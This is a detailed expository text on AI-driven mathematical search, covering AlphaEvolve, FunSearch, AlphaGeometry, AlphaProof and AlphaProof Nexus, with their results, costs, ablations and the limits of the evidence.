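In the time a language model takes to write one program, an ordinary search could usually test a huge number of candidate objects. Georgiev and colleagues therefore use what they call search mode, in which the evolved program is itself a search method. It receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. Its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One call to the model can thus start a search that tests millions of candidates with little computation.

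The programs tend to specialise as the run goes on. Early ones make large improvements to crude objects, and later ones make fine adjustments to good ones. The final object may come from a long chain of these programs, each starting from the previous one's result. People can still study that object, even though the programs that found it are hard to interpret.

In generalizer mode, the program must construct a good object for every problem size. FunSearch's starting program for cap sets, which sets all priorities to zero, is a crude example. It constructs a valid cap set in every dimension, but the one in dimension 8 has only 256 points. A program in search mode could return a larger set for dimension 8 without providing a way to construct one for dimension 9.

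In generalizer mode, the evaluator tests each program on a range of sizes and averages the scores. Georgiev and colleagues found that the programs generalised better when the prompt included earlier solutions only for small sizes. Showing that a construction works at all sizes takes a proof, even if it scores well at every size tested. For results on finite-field geometry, Georgiev and colleagues had other AI systems write such proofs and checked some of them by hand.

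The choice of mode affects how much people can learn from an explicit artifact. Generalizer mode returns a program that covers cases nobody has tried, which makes it close to a theory. Search mode may return only a list of numbers, which people can check exactly but may learn little from. The study normally used search mode when the goal was simply to find a good construction, so many of AlphaEvolve's records are explicit only in the sense that people can check them exactly.

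### Matrix multiplication with 48 products

Novikov and colleagues' most prominent result is a method, found by AlphaEvolve, that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains, the standard method for n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, or 8 for 2-by-2 matrices, and Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 in 1969. Strassen's method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the standard 64.

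The saving compounds when applying the method recursively to larger matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can be divided into 4-by-4 grids of blocks at six successive levels, and saving one multiplication in 49 at each level reduces the total by about 12%. The number of multiplications grows as n^2.7925, compared with n^2.8074 for Strassen's method.

AlphaEvolve found the 48 products by rewriting a search program rather than by writing them directly. It started from a standard numerical optimisation program that looks for ways to split matrix multiplication into a given number of products. Fifteen successive rewrites changed the program's optimiser, random starting values and scoring. The evaluator ran each version from many starting points and recorded the smallest number of products it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the coefficients to whole or half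 numbers so that the resulting method would be exact rather than approximate.

Novikov and colleagues present the result as the first improvement in 56 years for this setting, but methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, as they mention in a footnote. Those methods cannot be used on blocks, where the entries are themselves matrices. One trick, due to Shmuel Winograd, replaces ab + cd with (a + d)(c + b) − ac − db. If a and c come from the first matrix and b and d from the second, the products ac and db can each be reused for several entries of the answer, and a 4-by-4 multiplication takes 48 products in total. The trick works only if dc equals cd, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the MaplePrimes forum, gives a program that uses 46 multiplications and includes worksheets for several of these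 older methods.

Priority within the stricter setting is also in question, because Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that an earlier work had announced a similar result. AlphaEvolve's method needs complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed this requirement by finding a change of coordinates that turns the method's coefficients into ordinary fractions and keeps the number of multiplications at 48. Their version works in almost every number system, but not in those where 1 + 1 = 0. For matrices of zeros and ones with that arithmetic, DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had already reached 47. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists a 47-multiplication method for complex numbers as an unsolved problem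 and warns that more computing power alone might solve it without producing any mathematical insight.

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for matrix multiplication on 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved it on 14, which leaves 2 where it fell short. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 3-by-4 matrix times a 4-by-7 matrix from 66 to 63, but it did not improve on the best known count of 23 for two 3-by-3 matrices.

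### The matrix multiplication exponent

For very large matrices, the best theoretical methods need far fewer operations than any built from 4-by-4 blocks. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n to the power omega operations as n grows, where omega is an exponent whose exact value is unknown. In 2025 the best upper bound on omega was 2.371339. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered it to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*.

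The bound comes from an optimisation problem in which every valid solution proves some upper limit on omega. The researchers reformulated the problem so that they could solve a larger version, with about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000, and wrote a new optimiser for it. These changes alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then had AlphaEvolve improve the optimiser, which brought the total reduction to about 0.000162. AlphaEvolve therefore contributed about 40% of the reduction.

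Few demonstrations divide the credit so clearly, but even this one does not show how far the researchers would have got by spending the same time improving the optimiser themselves. Other groups are working on the same bound. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (October 2026) cites both the AlphaEvolve result and a paper with "a MacBook and a proof assistant" in its title.

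### Open problems in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%, which implies it fell short on about 5%. Many of the matched constructions may be impossible to improve. The improvements varied greatly in size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, where the previous record was 592. It reduced the side of a hexagon that holds a set of smaller hexagons from 4.000 to 3.942, but it lowered a bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem only from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

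The percentages describe a selected group of problems. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve found something new, and advised on how to present them to the system. Both later joined Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner in the study of 67 problems, both solved and unsolved. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of these, improved on several, and fell short of published results on others. Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they tried, including some they attempted only briefly, so their study is better evidence of how often the method works than a list of records would be.

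The 67 problems still leave out much of mathematics. The researchers could restate most of them as a search for an object with a high score. AlphaEvolve looks for examples of such objects, and, as with cap sets, finding one does not prove that no better one exists.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were "already within reach of current mathematics", where standard ideas are enough but finding the right combination takes more time than anyone has spent on it. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight. This fits the prediction that language models help most where a solution recombines known ideas. They also think conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, and other researchers have since surpassed some of AlphaEvolve's earlier records. Its practical advantage was that it could be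 applied to many problems, because preparing each one usually took no more than a few hours.

### Use in Google's data centres, chips and models

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. All the performance figures for this work come from Google, which has a commercial interest in them. Outsiders cannot check these figures the way they can check a matrix multiplication method.

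The best documented case is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processors, or the reverse, the leftover capacity is wasted. The evolved rule gives each machine a score of −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would take and m is the share of its free memory. The machine with the highest score gets the job. A job that would take half of both gives a score of −3. If it would take half the processing capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the score is −5.8. The rule thus steers jobs away from machines where they would use up one resource and leave the other unused.

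Novikov and colleagues evolved this rule in a simulator based on past workloads and tested it on more recent workloads that the search had not used. Google then introduced it across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year by then.

This case is direct evidence on whether requiring an explicit format hurts performance, because a neural network was a real alternative. Novikov and colleagues say that Google preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, because the code performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy. If so, the explicit format came with better performance. But they report neither the network's score nor the computation used for each approach, so readers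 can't tell whether a larger network would have performed better than the code.

AlphaEvolve also improved how Google's software divides large matrix multiplications into pieces. The new rule made that operation 23% faster on average and shortened the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the operation accounted for about 5% of training time. The developers used half of their matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for testing. The work took days instead of several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or instead of weeks according to the announcement.

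A third project sped up part of the attention calculation in an AI model by 32%. The evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. AlphaEvolve made a smaller contribution to chip design. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming Google chip, but other design tools independently found the same simplification.

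In May 2026, a year after AlphaEvolve's launch, Kohli and Vahdat reported further uses in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*. They write that it helped improve error correction in DNA sequencing, made disaster predictions more accurate, and showed potential for stabilising power grids, though only in simulations. Their summary gives no figures or baselines for these uses, so it does not show how well the method worked.

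### What a demonstration can establish

A single verified record is enough to show that code evolution can reach new results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that a result better than any known one cannot have come directly from the language model's training data. This argument is strong for the 512-point cap set but weaker when the developers may have missed an earlier publication, as the history of the 48-multiplication method illustrates.

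Records provide much less information about how often the method fails. FunSearch's success rate was about 3% per run for the 512-point cap and 60% for one of the admissible sets, and nobody could have predicted either figure from the problem statement. The deployments provide even less, because Google describes its successes without giving a failure rate. Someone with a new problem therefore has little basis for estimating AlphaEvolve's chance of solving it or how many runs to pay for.

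It is also hard to tell what produced a success. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and in one case telling the system that a better construction existed was enough for it to find one. A record may therefore depend as much on a person's hint as on the search. The language model, the stored programs and the evaluator's computing time also contribute, and separating their effects requires repeated runs with one component removed. Novikov and colleagues did this for two problems and found that each component they tested helped. Most published records have no such comparison, and a much simpler search with the same evaluator and amount of computation might have done as well.

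## Demonstrations in proof search: AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind has built three systems that search for proofs, even though a proof checker gives no smooth score to guide the search. In AlphaGeometry, a program that applies the rules of geometry exhaustively produces most of each proof. AlphaProof trains a network to estimate how many steps a proof still needs, and AlphaProof Nexus uses a language model to rank unfinished proofs.

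### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), proves theorems in plane geometry using a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine, ordinary software with fixed rules, deduces everything it can from the given facts. If it does not reach the theorem, the language model adds something to the diagram, usually a point, and the engine resumes.

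Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine finds nothing useful to deduce, so the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, from which the engine deduces that the angles at B and C are equal.

The engine has a fixed list of rules to try, but there are infinitely many points one could add to a diagram. Earlier programs chose these points with hand-written rules of thumb. AlphaGeometry uses the language model only to choose them. A useless point wastes time, but it cannot make a proof invalid if the engine works correctly.

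People have written very few geometry proofs in a form that a computer can read, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They created nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs used points that were not needed to state the conclusion. For example, the engine's proof that the line HA is perpendicular to BC used two other points, D and E, so the training example treated them as points that the model must learn to add. This process produced more than 100 million different theorems, none of which were test problems. About 9% of the theorems needed added points.

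AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 test problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading annual contest for school students. This is close to the estimated score of an average gold medallist. The best earlier program solved 10, and AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14 without the language model.

Later work weakens AlphaGeometry's score of 25 out of 30 as evidence for the language model. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) built a purely symbolic solver using Wu's method, a classic technique that turns geometry into polynomial equations. It solved four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry, and combining Wu's method with AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that even adding points at random solves 25 of the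 30, and that a better rule for choosing them solves 28.

### The limits of a geometric language

The 30 problems were those that AlphaGeometry's formal language could express. Trinh and colleagues could translate only 75% of the IMO's geometry problems since 2000, even after excluding those that mix geometry with combinatorics. The language could not express geometric inequalities, for example.

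Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, extended AlphaGeometry's language and improved its search. AlphaGeometry 2 uses a language model based on Gemini and runs several searches that share their results. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), its engine is about 100 times faster than the original's, and its model was trained on about ten times as much synthetic data. The first two rows below give the figures Chervonyi and colleagues report for all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and the last row is derived from those two.

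| | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the language can express | 66% | 88% |
| Problems solved | 54% | 84% |
| Solved, as a share of those it can express | 82% | 95% |

If AlphaGeometry 2 had still solved 82% of the problems it could express, the wider language alone would have raised the total from 54% to 72%, which is more than half of the improvement. Much of the loss from AlphaGeometry's format therefore came from problems it could not state, which more search could not have solved.

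*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a newer system with the same limit. It solves 44 of 50 IMO geometry problems, slightly more than AlphaGeometry 2. Most of the six it does not solve need calculations that its geometric language cannot express.

### AlphaProof's training problems

AlphaProof works in Lean, which can express far more mathematics than a geometric language can, but people had written too few problems in Lean to train a network. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) solves this shortage with autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language.

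The AlphaProof team trained a version of Gemini to translate problems into Lean, starting with about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. Where an expert translation existed, they used AlphaProof to try to prove that the model's new translation was equivalent to it, and added those it proved equivalent to the training data. The finished translator turned about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements by producing many versions of each.

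Many of these translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems, with one attempt at each. Wrong translations could still be useful for training. For example, if a translation leaves out the condition that a number is positive, the resulting statement may be false, but AlphaProof can still practise by disproving it. Lean can check the disproof without reference to the original problem.

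AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first learned from a large collection of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib. The main phase of training was reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof received statements, each with a randomly chosen instruction to prove or disprove it. Lean checked each attempt, and the network trained only on the successful proofs and disproofs.

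Training prioritized new statements and those that AlphaProof solved only on some attempts. It rarely returned to statements that AlphaProof had mastered or had repeatedly failed to solve.

This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, and the translation took about 100,000 more. A TPU-day is one day of computing on one TPU, a Google AI chip, so the two together would take a single chip nearly 500 years. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

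### Searching over proof steps

AlphaProof builds a proof one Lean tactic at a time. The network reads the facts established so far and the remaining goals, then suggests several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean runs each tactic and rejects those that fail. The search then extends the most promising branches, with a bonus for those it has explored little.

AlphaProof's network estimates how many steps n a proof still needs, and AlphaProof converts this estimate into a score of 0.99^(n−1). An unfinished proof that seems to need 10 more steps scores 0.91, and one that seems to need 50 scores 0.61. This gives failed proofs the partial credit that FunSearch lacked. The network learns to make these estimates from completed proofs.

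Some tactics split a goal into parts. To prove that a number is both even and greater than 10, for example, AlphaProof has to prove both claims. If one part needs 3 more steps and the other needs 8, it counts the distance to a complete proof as 8, the length of the longer branch. It concentrates its search on the part that looks harder, since proving the easy part is no use if the hard part can't be proved.

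### Training on variants of one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on that one problem. A Gemini model writes variants of it, including simpler cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems. For a problem about all functions with some property, one variant might ask only about straight-line functions. The model then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.

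A copy of AlphaProof's network then trains on the variants and the original problem with the same reinforcement learning. It can learn a technique from the easier variants, which it sometimes solves, and apply it to the original.

Hubert and colleagues tested both methods on past IMO problems, leaving out geometry because Mathlib did not yet support olympiad-style geometry well. They also used held-out problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. They break down the IMO results by subject in their supplement.

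| Average computing per problem | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics | IMO overall | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

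Performance kept rising with computation, as the optimistic reading of the bitter lesson predicts. But from the first row to the last, computation per problem increased by a factor of 360,000, while the overall IMO rate rose by only 25 percentage points, or about 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in computation.

Performance improved least in combinatorics, which was also the translator's weakest subject, with a success rate of 33% on the IMO sample, compared with 81% for algebra. Combinatorics may be harder for AlphaProof, or its problems may be harder to express well in Lean, but these results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

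### The 2024 olympiad

In July 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together attempted the six problems from that year's IMO. Experts translated the problems into formal language by hand. Four of the five problems given to AlphaProof required finding an answer, such as every function that satisfies an equation, and proving it correct. Gemini suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest.

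AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. It added a point E that made angle AEB a right angle, which created many of the similar triangles needed for the proof. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

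Each problem was worth seven points, so the four complete solutions earned 28 of 42. The gold-medal threshold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. One point for partial progress on either combinatorics problem would have been enough for gold. Human contestants routinely earn such points, but AlphaProof outputs only finished proofs.

The comparison with a silver medallist has other limits too. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours and read the problems in ordinary language. Google DeepMind had two prominent mathematicians mark the solutions under the contest's rules, but one contest has only six problems, so the benchmark results above are better evidence of AlphaProof's reliability.

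### AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof Nexus applies a general language model to research problems. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe several versions in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. The most complete version, which they used for most of their research, combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof and an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's.

The user supplies a Lean file that states the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof. The language model turns this into a proof sketch, an outline whose remaining gaps are also marked "sorry". It can add lemmas (intermediate claims) but may not change the theorem. After each edit, Lean compiles the file and returns any errors, which the model uses to correct the sketch.

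The model can also send the gaps to AlphaProof. If AlphaProof proves a gap, the system inserts the proof. If it disproves the gap, the sketch relies on a false claim. If it does neither, the model can break the gap into smaller lemmas and try again. The system stores solved gaps so that other sketches can reuse them.

Many copies of the model work at once and share a database of sketches. The system needs to rank the sketches to choose which to develop further, but Lean can't rank unfinished sketches that compile. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compares seven at a time, based on how clear and original each strategy is and how plausible its remaining gaps are.

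The system turns these rankings into Elo ratings, the type of score used in chess. In an example from Tsoukalas and colleagues, three earlier sketches for a problem have ratings of 1,480, 1,505 and 1,520. By their formula, a difference of 400 points makes one sketch ten times as strong as another, so the sketch rated 1,520 would rank above the one rated 1,480 only about 56% of the time. The search draws from the 64 highest-rated sketches and favours those it has used less often.

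These ratings are opinions, and a sketch can be rated highly without being close to a proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for a sample of problems that the system failed to solve. Many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the theorem. Others relied on lemmas that the model described as known results but that did not exist. Under the rating model's instructions, leaving out a proof's central idea is unacceptable, yet such sketches still ranked highest, perhaps because the others were worse.

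None of this affects the final check, in which separate software confirms that the proof compiles, proves the original statement, and contains no hidden "sorry" or extra axiom.

### A proof for Erdős problem 125

The mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators left more than a thousand open problems. Problem 125 concerns two sets of whole numbers. Set A contains the numbers written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, ...), and set B contains those written with only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, ...). The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far one counts.

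Small cases suggest that they do. Every number from 0 to 61 is a sum, and the first exceptions are 62 and 63. But larger gaps appear wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3^5 = 243 is close to 4^4 = 256. Below 243, the largest member of A is 121 (11111 in base 3) and the largest member of B is 85 (1111 in base 4). The largest possible sum of these members is 206, so none of the 36 numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum.

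The proof shows that such gaps repeat on larger scales. Divide the whole numbers into blocks of 243, numbered from 0. Any member of A is 243 times a smaller member of A, plus at most 121, and any member of B is 256 times a smaller member of B, plus at most 85. If the 256 were also 243, adding a member of A to a member of B would give 243 times a smaller sum, plus at most 206. A block could then contain sums only if its own number was a sum, and each of those blocks would end with a gap.

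Because 256 is 13 more than 243, the sums shift to the right in later blocks and eventually cover the gap. A closer pair of powers, such as 3^53 and 4^42, which differ by about 0.2%, delays this. The relative difference can be made as small as we like because the ratio of the logarithms of 4 and 3 is irrational. So for any number of blocks N, some pair is close enough that the gap remains in all of them.

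Let M be the smaller power in such a pair, and count up to M × N. Only blocks whose number is a sum can contain sums, and sums fill at most 99% of each of those blocks, so the share of sums up to M × N is at most 99% of the share up to N. The same argument then applies with M × N in place of N. After 500 rounds the share is below 1%, and it eventually falls below any fixed level, so the answer to the problem is no.

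In the example run that Tsoukalas and colleagues present, the model first put most of this argument into a single lemma, which AlphaProof could not prove. The model then split off two new lemmas, one stating that close pairs of powers exist and the other describing the gaps they create, and the original lemma combined them. AlphaProof proved all three.

The proof shows that the share of sums repeatedly drops to very low levels. Whether it rises again between these drops remains open. The problem refers specifically to the low points because the system first settled an earlier formal version that used a different definition of density.

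### Success rates on open problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. It proved 9 of the Erdős statements (2.5%) and 44 of the conjectures (8.9%). They put the cost at a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem. A simpler version without AlphaProof or the evolutionary search later proved the same 9 Erdős statements.

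Given these totals, someone with 100 similar Erdős statements could expect the system to prove two or three. A few hundred dollars does not cover the cost of finding out which statements the system can prove. If each of the 353 runs had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement proved. The real figure could be higher, since a failed run continued until it reached a limit of 3,000 rounds.

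How far the rates apply to other problems depends on how the problems were chosen. The Erdős set included every statement available in a public Lean collection in early February 2026, so the researchers did not pick favourable cases. But volunteers had translated only some of the more than 1,200 problems in the main catalogue, probably those that suit Lean best. For the sequences, a Gemini model chose 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, and eight of the 500 dropped out after a Lean update. The model was told to avoid famous problems and prefer good candidates for automatic proof, so the 8.9% probably overstates the rate for open sequence conjectures in general. But Gemini also translated the conjectures into Lean, and any mistranslations would lower the rate, because the researchers counted only proofs of correctly translated statements.

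The nine Erdős results also vary in importance. They come from seven numbered problems, two of which have two parts each. Both parts of problem 12 had been open since 1970, and several mathematicians had worked on them, but the answer to the second part implies the answer to the first. Someone noticed after the proofs appeared that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would also have worked. An OpenAI model independently solved problem 846, which also turned out to follow from an earlier published argument. The statement for problem 26 was a generalisation that Erdős did not pose. Georgiev and colleagues found a similar pattern with AlphaEvolve, whose successes were mostly within reach of existing methods.

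Results from collaborations with mathematicians are harder to summarise as a success rate. In algebraic geometry, the system attempted four open questions and solved two, one of which had been open for about 15 years. In optimisation, it improved a guarantee on how fast a known algorithm approaches its solution. The researchers had left the algorithm's step-size schedule unspecified, and the system designed a new schedule and proved that it works in the same search.

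The system did not prove 344 of the Erdős statements. Some may be beyond any known method, and others may have ordinary proofs that are awkward to write in Lean. Only the second group would count towards the format cost, and the success rate does not show how large that group is. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that most successes came in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often divide into manageable parts.

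## Controlled experiments on what makes the search work

A system's success could come from the language model, the search procedure around it, extra training during the search, or how people formulated the problem. Researchers use ablations and baselines to find out which of these matter. In an ablation, they remove or replace one part of the system and run it again. A baseline is a simpler method given the same budget.

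### Removing parts of FunSearch

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their ablations of FunSearch on a large admissible set, one of the structures used to combine small caps into large ones. A full-size set here has 3,003 vectors. They ran each version five times and generated about 2.5 million programs per run.

| Version | Runs that found a full-size set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
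| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One population instead of separate islands | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, only the starting prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No hand-written skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

With only five runs of each version, these counts are weak evidence. If complete FunSearch and a version with no successes were equally good and found two full-size sets between them in ten runs, both sets would come from complete FunSearch 22% of the time. The average size of the sets is better evidence, and by that measure the skeleton and evolution mattered most. The version without evolution sampled millions of programs from the same starting prompt, so the number of samples alone does not explain FunSearch's success.

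StarCoder, a model with 15 billion parameters, did slightly worse than Codey, but it found sets large enough to beat the previous bound on cap set capacity. Other runs replaced the language model with random edits that inserted, deleted and changed arithmetic operations. Even after more than 50 million programs, these runs stayed at least 240 vectors short of a full-size set. The researchers also had to keep adding operations by hand, although they knew what good programs looked like. A language model was therefore necessary here, though the exact choice mattered less. Random edits did better than the researchers expected, and they attribute this to the skeleton and the evolutionary search.

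They estimate that one experiment with two million StarCoder samples costs $800 to $1,400 on rented machines.

### Cheaper models and parallel threads

Novikov and colleagues ablated parts of AlphaEvolve and found that every part they tested was useful. Georgiev and colleagues later measured how much the choice of model matters. They compared an expensive model with one that costs about 1/15 as much per input token and 1/30 as much per output token. They tested both on an autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how flat a function can be after it is combined with a shifted copy of itself. Programs for this problem run quickly and receive a smooth score.

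Over 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, it cost roughly a tenth as much to use, and beating the best published bound cost only a few dollars. On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, from finite-field geometry, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. More samples could make up for a weaker model on the easier problem, but apparently not on the harder one. The earlier arithmetic predicts this result if the cheap model is very unlikely to generate the necessary programs.

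Some runs that used only expensive models did worse than runs that occasionally called a cheaper, weaker one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's ideas are worse on average but more varied.

They also ran AlphaEvolve on the same inequality with 2, 5, 10 and 20 parallel threads, averaging over 100, 40, 20 and 10 runs respectively. With 20 threads it passed the published bound much sooner than with 2, but it needed more calls in total. The threads share their best constructions, but each works partly on its own, so many calls probably start from a construction that another thread is about to improve. Using more threads is therefore better when saving time matters more than saving money.

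### Twenty dollars a problem

FunSearch's ablations used a weak model and millions of samples. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked whether elaborate search procedures still help when the model is strong and the budget is small. They gave each method $20 for each of nine problems from AlphaEvolve's original study. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they tested ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system with tens of adjustable settings.

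The simpler baseline, random sampling, repeatedly sends the model the same prompt and keeps the best program. The other, sequential sampling, requests 20 programs, then adds three that ran without errors, with their scores, to the next prompt. It chooses those three at random, not by score, and starts over after ten rounds. Both baselines used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve used a mixture of Gemini 2.5 models. Every method received the same prompts, which contained very little mathematical advice.

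| Problem | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
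| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Largest over smallest distance, 16 points (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three, so the two methods were about level. Random sampling was somewhat behind ShinkaEvolve, with two wins, two ties and five losses. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

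The study has only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck could have changed several results. But it was not set up to make ShinkaEvolve look bad. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, where Risi works, and Robert Lange, ShinkaEvolve's lead author, helped with the runs. The researchers also adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive with its default ones.

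Gideoni and colleagues found much the same outside mathematics. They tested ten problems that involved writing heuristics for hard optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per method, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a code evolution system built for such contests, on six, but random sampling did so on only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so both baselines needed to read error messages and fix their code, even where they could do without a sophisticated way of choosing parent programs.

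### The kissing number

The 11-dimensional kissing number is the clearest exception. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while the baselines reached at most 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. According to Gideoni and colleagues, a language model usually starts this problem by writing out positions directly instead of extending a known construction. Reaching 593 that way would take a long series of improvements.

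This result does not necessarily favour evolution, since ShinkaEvolve is also evolutionary and scored lowest of the three. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, and nobody outside Google can vary those separately. But the gap weakens Gideoni and colleagues' expectation that their findings will hold at much larger budgets, because a method that looks no better than random sampling after $20 can keep improving long after random sampling has stalled.

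### Evidence for the evolutionary parts

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about search machinery in *CodeEvolve*. Their open system, which has the same name, keeps separate islands of programs and shows the model a program's ancestors, along with two or three other successful programs as inspiration. It also stores programs of different kinds so that one approach cannot displace the rest. They compared the system with a plainer evolutionary search and with a version that repeatedly sent the starting prompt, which is much like random sampling.

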